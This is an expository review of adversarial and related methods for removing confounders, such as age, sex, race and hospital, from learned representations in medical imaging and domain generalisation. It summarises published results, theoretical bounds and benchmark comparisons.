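Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained a network to detect HIV infection from brain scans. Their 122 patients averaged 51 years old and their 223 healthy controls 45, so estimating age would help a network guess the diagnosis. Their adversary predicts age from the encoder's representation of the scan. Because age is continuous, they score the adversary by the squared correlation between predicted and true age, which the encoder is trained to reduce. If no adversary can predict age with any correlation, the average age is the same for every value of the representation, although the spread of ages may still differ.

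Zhao and colleagues train the adversary only on healthy controls. All controls have the same diagnosis, so the adversary can't infer age from diagnosis, and the encoder can't defeat it by hiding the diagnosis. This enforces conditional independence between the features and age within one group. They chose the controls because HIV speeds up brain ageing. In a patient, an old-looking brain can be a sign of infection, and a penalty on patients would discourage the encoder from encoding that sign. Each training step first updates the encoder and task classifier on scans from both groups, then the adversary on controls, then the encoder against the adversary, again on controls.

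They evaluated the network by five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the rest, and repeats until every scan has been tested once. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on controls. The age-matched subset has 122 people from each group.

| Test participants | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
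| Age-matched subset | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Younger people in the subset | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Older people in the subset | 75.3% | 82.4% |

The ordinary network detected 36% of the younger patients, and adversarial training raised this to 63%. The gain on the age-matched subset was statistically significant (*p* = 0.035), but it amounts to about 14 people out of 244. Zhao and colleagues also trained a fresh probe on the controls' representations. Its predictions correlated with true age at 0.95 after ordinary training and 0.12 after adversarial training. This is much less leakage than Elazar and Goldberg found in tweets, though the probe, like the adversary, used only data from healthy people.

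The second task was to predict the sex of 674 adolescents from brain scans. The confounder was a pubertal development score, which was higher on average for girls. In theory, either sex could serve as the fixed group for the adversary.

| Training | Everyone | Matched subset | Early puberty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% |
| Adversary trained on both sexes | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
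| Adversary trained on girls | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% |
| Adversary trained on boys | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% |

The adversary trained on both sexes lowered accuracy even on the matched subset, as expected from the conflict between marginal independence and accuracy. The adversary trained on girls also lowered it, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to few girls having low development scores, whereas the boys covered the whole range. The adversary trained on boys raised accuracy by 8.3 points in early puberty but by only 1.2 on the whole matched subset. A developer would need a matched validation set to find out which group to train the adversary on.

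In the third task, the network estimated bone age from 12,611 hand X-rays, with sex as the confounder. Because bone age is continuous, Zhao and colleagues couldn't train the adversary on a group that shared a single value. They instead trained it on a resampled set with 1,000 boys and 1,000 girls from each ten-month interval between 75 and 175 months. The average error fell from 13.8 to 11.2 months, while an adversary trained on all the children made almost no difference. But it isn't clear that a shortcut caused the original error. The boys were 16 months older on average, so a network that used sex as a cue for age should underestimate girls' ages, but the network trained without an adversary overestimated them relative to boys'.

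Zhao and colleagues also warn that if patients and controls don't overlap in age at all, no method that relies on the data alone can guarantee that the bias is removed. In *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, Leming, Das and Im (2023) later trained an adversarial network on 17,076 brain scans from routine care. They report better detection of Alzheimer's disease, but they combined the network with a second method that excludes unfamiliar scans, so the adversary's own contribution is unclear.

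### The adversary compared with rebalancing

The labels that train an adversary can also be used to rebalance the data. Müller and Berens compared the two approaches, along with several other penalties, on three datasets:

| Dataset | Label | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (Morpho-MNIST) | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | Pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex |
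| Eye scans (OCT) | Drusen, which are deposits under the retina | An artificial filter that weakens a narrow band of spatial frequencies |

They selected training images so that label and confounder agreed 95% of the time, while keeping the labels about equally common and the confounder values about equally common. They used five-fold cross-validation, kept each patient's images within one fold for the medical datasets, and chose the model with the lowest validation loss. The networks were small, were not pretrained, and produced a representation of only four numbers. For the penalties based on distance correlation, mutual information and MMD, two of the numbers were for the label and two for the confounder. For rebalancing, they oversampled the rare combinations of label and confounder.

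Each model was then tested on the dataset's original test set, a balanced one, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images had combinations that were rare in training. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is chance. Leakage is how accurately a new probe predicted the confounder from the part of the representation used for the diagnosis. The probe classified each image in the balanced test set by its 30 nearest neighbours, and chance is also 50%.

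| Method | X-rays: balanced | X-rays: inverted | X-rays: leakage | Eye scans: balanced | Eye scans: inverted | Eye scans: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 46 | 85% | 92 | 74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 67% | 96 | 90 | 80% |
| Adversary | 83 | 64 | 69% | 97 | 93 | 76% |
| Adversary and rebalancing | 85 | 72 | 61% | 97 | 92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 76% | 95 | 88 | 77% |
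| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 54% | 99 | 98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 88 | 85 | 52% | 97 | 97 | 53% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 86 | 84 | 50% | 98 | 97 | 54% |
| MMD | 74 | 49 | 82% | 94 | 82 | 88% |
| MMD and rebalancing | 82 | 77 | 60% | 97 | 93 | 96% |

After rounding, every method scored the same on the original X-ray test as on the balanced one. Every method scored 98 or 99 on the original eye scans, which had no filter. On the inverted digits, ordinary training scored 88, the adversary 96, rebalancing 97, and the best methods 98.

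The methods differ most clearly on the inverted X-ray test, where the adversary scored 18 points higher than ordinary training and rebalancing scored 38 points higher. Adding the adversary to rebalancing lowered the inverted score from 84 to 72 and the balanced score from 88 to 85. Unstable training is a more likely cause of these drops than the conflict between marginal independence and accuracy, since the combination's inverted score had a standard deviation of nine points across the five folds. The conflict can't explain the drops because label and sex are unrelated in the rebalanced data, so hiding sex shouldn't require hiding the effusion. On the inverted eye scans, the adversary, rebalancing and the combination all scored between 90 and 93, with standard deviations of four to nine points, so these results don't reliably rank them.

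As the theory predicts, distance correlation barely helped with the X-rays on its own but was among the best methods with rebalancing. The success of mutual information without rebalancing is harder to explain, because that penalty is also meant to enforce marginal independence. The probe identified effusions with 80% accuracy from this model's representation. At that accuracy, the predicted diagnosis would match the patient's sex about 77% of the time in the correlated training data, so the representation can't have been independent of sex there. Perhaps the estimator understated the mutual information, making the penalty weaker than intended.

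Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with a penalty works best. The eye scan results support this, since adding distance correlation to rebalancing raised the inverted score from 90 to 98 and nearly eliminated the variation between folds. On the X-rays, the same addition gained one point, well within the variation between folds. With the addition, training converged in three minutes instead of two, compared with 19 for the adversary alone and 52 for mutual information. An earlier version of the benchmark, *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024), also found rebalancing surprisingly effective and the adversary weaker on its medical task.

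#### Leakage and accuracy

Less leakage didn't mean a better inverted score across datasets. The adversary leaked less on the X-rays (69%) than on the eye scans (76%), but its inverted score was 64 on the X-rays and 93 on the eye scans. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because a patient's sex and an artificial filter affect an image in different ways, but the same thing happened within each dataset. On the X-rays, adding the adversary to rebalancing reduced leakage from 67% to 61% and also reduced the inverted score. On the eye scans, leakage of the filter was 96% for MMD with rebalancing, which still scored 93, the same as the adversary.

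Leakage and accuracy were more closely related when leakage was low. The three methods that leaked least (50% to 55% on both medical datasets) also had the best scores on the inverted eye scans, and their X-ray scores were as good as any. A representation with almost no trace of the confounder seems to be a good sign if it still identifies the disease.

#### The effect of correlation strength

Müller and Berens also varied how often the label and confounder agreed in training. On the digits, no method helped much at 85% agreement or below. Most methods gained 5 to 10 points over ordinary training at 95% agreement, and the best gained 25 to 30 at 98%. On the eye scans, gains appeared at around 90% agreement and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. The adversary was competitive on the scans at 95% but not at 98%, with or without rebalancing.

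On the X-rays, several methods already helped at correlations of 70% to 85%. The adversary alone did worse above 90%, while the adversary with rebalancing stayed stable up to 98%. This pattern fits the theory, because enforcing marginal independence reduces accuracy more as the correlation grows, and rebalancing removes this loss. An adversary without rebalancing may therefore be least reliable when the shortcut is strongest.

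### Testing whether a diagnosis depends on age or race

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) use gradient reversal to test for shortcut learning rather than to remedy it. They attach a second classifier that predicts a patient's age from the representation, and multiply that classifier's gradient by a chosen number before passing it to the encoder. A positive number makes the encoder keep more information about age, zero gives ordinary training, and a negative number reverses the gradient. They train with 25 different numbers and five random seeds for each, which gives 125 models that encode age to different degrees.

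For each model, they measure how accurately a new linear predictor recovers age and how much the model's error rates vary with age. If the models that encode less information about age are consistently fairer, they conclude that the model uses age as a shortcut. The table gives the correlation between the age predictor's error and the unfairness of the diagnosis, so a negative value indicates a shortcut.

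| Task and training data | Average age difference between people with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3 years | −0.22 (*p* = 0.016) |
| Effusion, deliberately biased data | 11 years | −0.67 (*p* < 0.001) |
| Effusion, balanced data | About 0 | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne, skin photographs | 19 years | −0.18 (*p* = 0.07) |

The effusion models also show that leakage alone establishes little. Brown and colleagues compared balanced-data and biased-data models that encoded age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting age. But performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age in the balanced-data models and by 47% per decade in the biased-data models.

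The acne classifier encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive in older patients, but changing the amount of encoded age did not significantly change its fairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as a condition that looks different in different groups. The acne classifier's correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, so the test doesn't clearly distinguish the two cases. Reversing the gradient may also damage features needed for diagnosis, an objection that Kumar and colleagues raised against amnesic probing. Brown and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding models with an AUROC below 0.8.

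They ran the same test for race in detecting enlarged hearts and found a correlation of 0.47 between encoded race and unfairness. Some of the fairer models performed as well as the original. For effusion, gradient reversal roughly halved the unfairness of the models trained on biased data but slightly reduced their performance. Balancing the data worked better, producing fairer models than the original data did, with practically the same AUROC (0.883 compared with 0.882).

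### Fairness at one hospital and at new ones

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether fairness carries over to new hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks and four attributes: age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race. The six training methods included ordinary training, resampling, Group DRO, an adversary, and a conditional adversary. They defined the fairness gap for diseases as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed, and for the task "no finding" as the difference in the share of sick patients it called healthy.

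Ordinary models had gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. Models that encoded more about an attribute also tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of task and attribute that Yang and colleagues highlight. Brown and colleagues also found that encoding and unfairness can rise together among models trained on the same data, but they showed that this relation did not hold when the training data differed.

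Within the Boston data, the adversary and Group DRO could nearly close the gap with little loss of AUROC. But for "no finding", fairer models had lower precision, and their predicted probabilities were accurate for some groups but not others.

Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. A model with a high AUROC in Boston generally had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relation was only weakly positive. One cause is that a change of hospital can affect groups differently. When a model trained on Californian X-rays was tested on the Boston data, the share of sick patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8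 for men.

Among models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model, choosing the one that encoded the least about the attribute gave smaller gaps at new sites, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the original data. Adversarial training had the smallest average gap at new sites of the training methods compared, across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. The reported *p*-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a rank test on two sets of 42 results can't produce. The test probably treated 1,000 resamples of the same results as independent observations, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

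This is one of the better results for adversarial training, but it concerns fairness, not accuracy, and a fairness gap can shrink because the model gets worse for the group it used to serve better. The ordinary adversary did best, which is surprising because the gap compares patients who are all sick, and that should favour the conditional adversary. Larger models haven't solved the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a leading chest X-ray model encodes race and underdiagnoses Black, female and younger patients across five datasets.

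### Removing the hospital's signature

Since 2025, much of the work on hospitals as confounders has concerned pathology foundation models, large networks that turn images of tissue into general-purpose representations. Each laboratory stains and scans its slides slightly differently. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, could identify the hospital from these representations with 88–98% accuracy, according to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*. An earlier study, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), links this hospital information to diagnostic errors. Classifiers that used the representations often mistook one type of cancer for another from the same medical centre.

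Adversarial training can remove some of this information. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) kept the foundation model frozen and trained a small adapter on its output, using gradient reversal from a classifier that predicted the hospital. The hospital became much harder to predict, while disease accuracy stayed level or improved, particularly outside the training domains. An earlier version of the work, *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (Zhang, 2025), found that adversarial training reduced hospital information and left accuracy largely unchanged.

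Results on chest X-rays were less encouraging. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) trained an encoder on X-rays from two sources without using diagnoses. The encoder learned to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same image, and in one version an adversary also tried to predict the source. They then froze the encoder, trained a linear pneumonia classifier on one source, and tested it on a third dataset.

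The adversary reduced a newly trained probe's accuracy at identifying the source from 98.9% to 85.0%. It also lowered AUROC on the third dataset from 0.780 to 0.724 and raised the standard deviation over three seeds from 0.02 to 0.10. On another test set, AUROC was higher with the adversary (0.800) than without it (0.731), but that set contained only eight pneumonia cases. Bouaziz and Chebouba chose the adversary's strength partly by its performance on target data, so a developer without such data might get worse results. By contrast, training the encoder on both sources raised AUROC on the third dataset from 0.674 to 0.780.

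Aligning each disease class separately has given more consistent gains. Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026), in *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, fine-tuned foundation models with an MMD penalty that compares images of the same cancer type from different hospitals. The penalty aims to make the models' features independent of the hospital, given the label. On two types of lung cancer, balanced accuracy at a new hospital rose from 78.8% to 84.9% when unlabelled images from that hospital were available for training. With training images from four other hospitals and none from the new one, it rose from 81.6% to 83.8%.

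The first method relies on guessed labels for the new hospital's images, and it works less well when the classes there are unbalanced. With a 70/30 split, the gain fell from 6.0 points to 1.7. Vardi and colleagues did not test an adversary, so their results don't establish that MMD is better than one.

Correcting the representations after training has had mixed results. ComBat, a standard statistical method, estimates and removes each hospital's effect on the average and spread of every feature. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), ComBat lowered a combined measure of performance and robustness in 34 of 48 configurations. Kömen and colleagues found that corrections after training reduced but didn't eliminate errors caused by the hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the foundation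 models themselves made biology more prominent relative to the hospital in the representations of every model tested.

*CIV-DG* also addresses the problem that patients aren't randomly assigned to hospitals. Its adversary, which the paper calls a critic, receives the hospital and the patient's age and sex instead of the representation, and searches for a pattern in the model's prediction errors. If the model errs towards "sick" at one hospital and "healthy" at another, among patients of similar age and the same sex, the critic finds the pattern and the model is penalized. A difference between hospitals that comes only from the age and sex of their patients isn't penalized.

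Bai and colleagues trained on two of three chest X-ray sources at a time and tested on the third. Average AUROC was 80.1% with ordinary training, 81.4% with a critic that ignored age and sex, and 84.2% with the full method. However, a control version, apparently with random hospital labels, reached 82.5%. More than half of the full method's improvement over ordinary training therefore seems to have come from something other than hospital information, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged overfitting.

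## When the attribute is the data source: accuracy on unseen domains

A domain is a source of data, such as a hospital, a camera, a website or a style of drawing. A domain adversary predicts which domain an input came from. Anyone who assembles a dataset from several sources already has the domain labels, and doesn't need to know what the shortcut feature is. But training against the adversary penalises the model for encoding any difference between domains, including harmless and useful ones.

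Developers use domain adversaries for domain adaptation and domain generalisation. In domain adaptation, they have labelled data from a source domain and unlabelled data from the target domain, where they will use the model. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on the email of current users and adapted to a new user who hasn't marked any messages yet. The adversary learns to tell the new user's email from the current users'. In domain generalisation, developers have no data from the target domain, so the adversary can only learn to tell the current users apart, and the filter has to work for users who sign up later.

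For domain adaptation, theory gives an upper bound on the target error, but the bound includes a term that can't be measured without target labels. Domain generalisation has no such bound unless one assumes that whatever the training domains have in common also holds in the new domain.

### The bound behind the method

Apart from a correction for sample size, the bound by Ben-David and colleagues that underlies Ganin and colleagues' method is

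target error ≤ source error + *D* + *J*.

*J* is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier of the kind under consideration can achieve. *D* measures how different the domains look. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of such classifiers, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs.

The bound follows from three inequalities. A classifier's target error is at most the best joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most *D* higher than on the source, where it is at most the sum of their source errors.

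*D* is useful because a domain classifier can estimate it without task labels. The classifier must be flexible enough to mark the inputs on which any two task classifiers disagree. If the best such classifier is wrong on a share *e* of an equal mixture of source and target inputs, then *D* = 1 − 2*e*. An error of 45% gives *D* = 0.1, so the target error can exceed the source error by at most ten percentage points plus *J*. An error of 10% gives *D* = 0.8, which makes the bound useless for a two-class task. Gradient reversal trains the encoder to reduce both the source error and *D*.

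The remaining quantity, *J*, is constant for fixed inputs, and probably small if a person could label both domains by the same rule. But during adversarial training the representation keeps changing, and *J* changes with it.

### Perfect alignment with every answer wrong

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an example in which the source error and *D* are both zero and the target error is 100%. Each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that outputs 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain, so *J* is zero at first.

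Their encoder adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones. This spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so no adversary can tell them apart. The last column of the table shows another encoder, which records the distance from 0.5.

| Input | Domain | Label | Shifting encoder | Distance encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | Source | 0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| −0.1 | Source | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
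| 1.1 | Target | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1.9 | Target | 0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

When the shifting encoder maps a source input and a target input to the same point, they always have opposite labels. Every classifier is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at each point. Its source and target errors sum to 1, so reducing the source error increases the target error. The bound still holds, but only because *J* has risen from 0 to 1.

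The distance encoder also aligns the domains perfectly, and a classifier that predicts 1 when the distance is below 1 is always correct in both domains. The two encoders score the same on the training objective, so only target labels could show which one training had produced.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give an example that is closer to a shortcut. Each input has two numbers, and the label depends on whether the second is positive. In the source the two numbers always have opposite signs, and in the target they always have the same sign. An encoder that keeps only the first number gives zero source error and 100% target error. The first number's correlation with the label reverses between domains, but its own distribution is the same in both, so the adversary cannot use it to tell them apart.

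### What the encoder merges

The underlying problem, according to Johansson and colleagues, is that an encoder can give different inputs the same representation. Suppose it merges two kinds of photograph, one that always shows a waterbird and one that always shows a landbird. If the first kind makes up 90% of the merged photographs in the source and 10% in the target, the best prediction in the source is "waterbird", which is wrong 10% of the time there and 90% of the time in the target. Each photograph would have the same label in either domain, but the probability of each label given the merged representation would differ between domains.

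They proved that restricting classifiers to those that work through an encoder can lower *D* but not raise it, and can raise *J* but not lower it. Their own bound has a separate term for the information that matters more in the target than in the source. This term is zero if the encoder is invertible, meaning that the input can be recovered from the representation. The term can't be measured without target labels, but they suggest that training the encoder to allow reconstruction of the input should keep it small.

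They also argue that adaptation doesn't require matching the two distributions. It's enough for the source to contain plenty of examples like those in the target, since developers can then give those examples more weight. A target made up of a subset of the source's inputs may need no adaptation, even though a domain classifier could distinguish the two.

### When the domains have different shares of each label

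If waterbirds make up 40% of the photographs in one place and 10% in another, aligning the representations conflicts with accuracy, just as marginal independence did for the two backgrounds. Zhao and colleagues proved that

source error + target error ≥ ½(*d*(labels) − *d*(representations))²,

provided the first distance is at least as large as the second. Here *d* is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains' distributions. It is the square root of the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, and it lies between 0 and 1 when measured in bits.

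If the representations of the two bird populations are perfectly aligned, the source and target errors must add up to at least about 4.6%. The direct argument used earlier for photographs with different backgrounds raises this lower limit to 30%, because the classifier must answer "waterbird" equally often in both populations. A classifier with no source errors would therefore be wrong on at least 30% of the target examples. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that reducing the source error while aligning the representations is fundamentally flawed when label shares differ between source and target.

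Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks to transfer between three digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten or so iterations, then gradually declined while source accuracy kept rising. The bound predicts this pattern, but a harmful alignment like the one in their constructed example could also produce it. Either way, a developer without target labels couldn't tell when to stop training.

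Johansson and colleagues varied the label shares by removing more and more of the ten digits from the target. When the source and target came from the same digit collection, an ordinary network needed no adaptation, but the adversarial network's target error rose steadily as digits were removed. When the target digits were on photographic backgrounds instead, adversarial training helped at first, but it did no better than training on the source alone once enough digits were missing.

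They then froze the encoder and retrained the classifier with target labels. The retrained classifier did almost as well as a network trained with target labels throughout, so the encoder had kept the digits distinguishable. The source-trained classifier probably made errors because the encoder had mapped digits to regions that this classifier assigned to other digits.

### A separate adversary for each class

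Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, try to avoid the conflict caused by differing label shares by comparing domains within each class. For birds, one adversary would tell the places apart using only waterbirds, and another using only landbirds. A third would use all the classes, weighted so that each counts equally in every domain. In a five-class task, for example, a class that makes up 10% of a domain gets a weight of 0.2/0.1 = 2.

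Each class adversary trains on only part of the data, and Li and colleagues warn that it can overfit when a class has few examples. Matching classes across the training domains also does not establish how common those classes will be in the target. Li and colleagues and the related *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) both give guarantees that the joint distribution of representations and labels will match, but these hold only if the target has the same class shares as the training data. In adaptation, the target images also have no labels by which to sort them into classes.

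Li and colleagues tested the method on one unseen domain at a time. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four photograph collections. Each rotation angle is a domain in the rotated digits.

| Unseen domain | Ordinary training | One domain adversary | Class-conditional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits at 0° | 75.4% | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| Digits at 30° | 93.4% | 94.2% | 94.9% |
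| Digits at 60° | 94.5% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Digits at 90° | 79.6% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| VLCS (average) | 67.3% | 68.2% | 69.6% |
| PACS (average) | 65.3% | 67.6% | 68.9% |

The class-conditional method did best in every row, by modest margins. On the digits, the choice of training domains mattered more than the choice of method. Angles of 30° and 60° lie between angles in the training data, while 0° and 90° lie outside their range, and every method was more than ten points less accurate at the outer angles than at the inner ones.

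### What several domains can reveal about a new one

Invariance across the training domains is informative about a cue only if the cue's relation to the label varies among them. Suppose the bird photographs come from two places, A and B, each with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds and equal numbers of water and land backgrounds. Background and bird agree in 95% of A's photographs and 75% of B's. If the representation contains only the background, an ordinary domain adversary can identify the place only 50% of the time, because water is equally common in both. A class-conditional adversary can reach 60%. Among waterbirds, 95% of A's photographs and 75% of B's have water, so it can guess A for water and B for land. Training against this adversary therefore discourages the encoder from representing the background.

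If background and bird type agreed 95% of the time in both places, neither adversary would have anything to detect, and the background would appear to be an invariant feature. A classifier that relied on it would then fail in a third place where waterbirds often stand on land. The same limitation applies when cue and label always coincide.

Two domains may also be too few when several cues vary. If waterbirds in B have water backgrounds less often than those in A, and appear in bright light less often by the same amount, the encoder can keep "water minus brightness", whose average among waterbirds is the same in both domains. Each further domain adds one condition that such combinations must meet. To rule out every weighted sum of *k* cues by comparing averages, training therefore needs at least *k* + 1 domains, and the cues must vary independently among them. Comparing whole distributions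 can rule out more combinations with fewer domains, but it needs more data.

Even training on enough varied domains doesn't help if the relation between the causal features and the label changes in the new domain. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) shows that, in that case, a model that relies only on the causal features and is optimal on the training domains can't be optimal on the new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that every domain generalization method assumes some type of invariance and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

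### Comparisons under equal tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite, DomainBed, because earlier studies had used different networks, data splits and tuning procedures. They compared nine methods on seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains when they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains.

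| Dataset | Ordinary training | Domain adversary | Class-conditional adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.6% | 82.8% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 48.4% | 47.6% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.4% | 66.1% |

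The adversaries gained about a point on VLCS and somewhat less on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, but lost more on the other datasets. None of the other six methods improved on ordinary training by more than a point on average either. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives later figures from the same project for all the datasets except DomainNet. These are even closer, at 70.9% for ordinary training, 70.7% for the domain adversary and 70.2% for the class-conditional one.

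The result on PACS reverses that of Li and colleagues, mainly because the average accuracy of ordinary training rose from 65.3% in their study to 85.7% in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute the strength of their ordinary models to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning. They note that some rival methods might also improve with similar care.

Choosing settings by holding out one training domain at a time seems closer to the real problem, but it lowered accuracy. Ordinary training averaged 63.8% and the domain adversary 61.2%, and much of the difference came from unstable results on the two datasets of digits. When settings were chosen on the test domain itself, which no developer could do, ordinary training averaged 68.9% and the adversary 68.2%, so poor tuning doesn't explain why the adversary fails to beat ordinary training.

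Of the seven datasets, only Colored MNIST tests shortcut removal directly, because it alone has a cue whose relation to the label changes between domains. With settings chosen on the test domain, accuracy there was 62.0% for the class-conditional adversary, 58.3% for the ordinary adversary and 58.5% for ordinary training. This fits the argument about places A and B. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain, reached 70.2%. But these advantages disappeared when settings were chosen using only the training domains, where relying on colour still improves accuracy.

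#### With unlabelled data from the target

Domain adversaries might do better at adaptation, which they were designed for. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested this on datasets whose domains differ for practical reasons, such as the country a satellite photographed. They tuned every method on labelled data from a separate validation domain. The next table gives results on the test domains, with higher numbers being better.

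| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Domain adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, new cameras | F1 score | 32.2 | 31.9 |
| Land use, later years | Worst region's accuracy | 34.8% | 34.6% |
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0% | 68.4% |
| Wealth, new countries | Worst correlation | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Molecules, new structures | Average precision | 28.3 | 20.4 |
| Reviews, new writers | 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2% | 53.3% |

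Adversarial training used unlabelled target data in every task except the first, where it used images from other cameras. It never beat ordinary training. The tumour results vary a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 9 points, but adversarial training also did much worse than ordinary training on wealth and molecules. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause, because the same code beat ordinary training on the shift from photographs to sketches, the kind of shift that earlier studies had favoured.

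Two methods without an adversary worked better on the tumour images. Random colour changes, which imitate differences in staining between hospitals, raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0%. Pretraining on the unlabelled images reached 91.4%. However, most of the methods that Sagawa and colleagues tried did not improve on ordinary training in most tasks.

### Large pretrained encoders

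These benchmarks are several years old, and many recent papers copy their adversarial scores instead of rerunning the method. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), for example, takes its PACS figures for both adversaries from DomainBed. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran the class-conditional adversary on the same type of network as DomainBed. The adversary scored 66.7% on Office-Home and 48.9% on Terra Incognita, compared with 67.1% and 49.0% for ordinary training.

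*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a much larger gap. Averaged over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet, ordinary training scored 59.8% and the domain adversary 52.2%. DomainBed's figures for the same four datasets average 60.4% and 59.2%, so ordinary training scores about the same in both studies, but the adversary's score depends heavily on how it is run. The 2026 paper proposes looking for features that only some of the training domains share, which relaxes the requirement that every feature be invariant across all of them.

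Better pretraining has changed the scores far more than any adversary has. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained linear classifiers on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images from the web. Ordinary training on a mid-sized CLIP encoder reached 95.0% on PACS. Giving the classifier information about the domain, which adversarial training tries to remove, raised this to 96.8%. With the largest CLIP encoder, accuracy was around 98.6%, and the domain information made little difference.

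Such scores may overstate how well the models generalise, because web training data includes many sketches and cartoons. Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, cite a study in which CLIP, retrained only on natural images, did about as poorly on unfamiliar domains as models trained on ImageNet alone. They therefore made CLIP partly forget one benchmark, DomainNet, before fine-tuning it on ImageNet and testing it on 33 other datasets.

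| Training after forgetting | ImageNet only | ImageNet and captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.6% | 49.0% |
| Domain adversary | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Son and colleagues' method | 48.6% | 52.1% |

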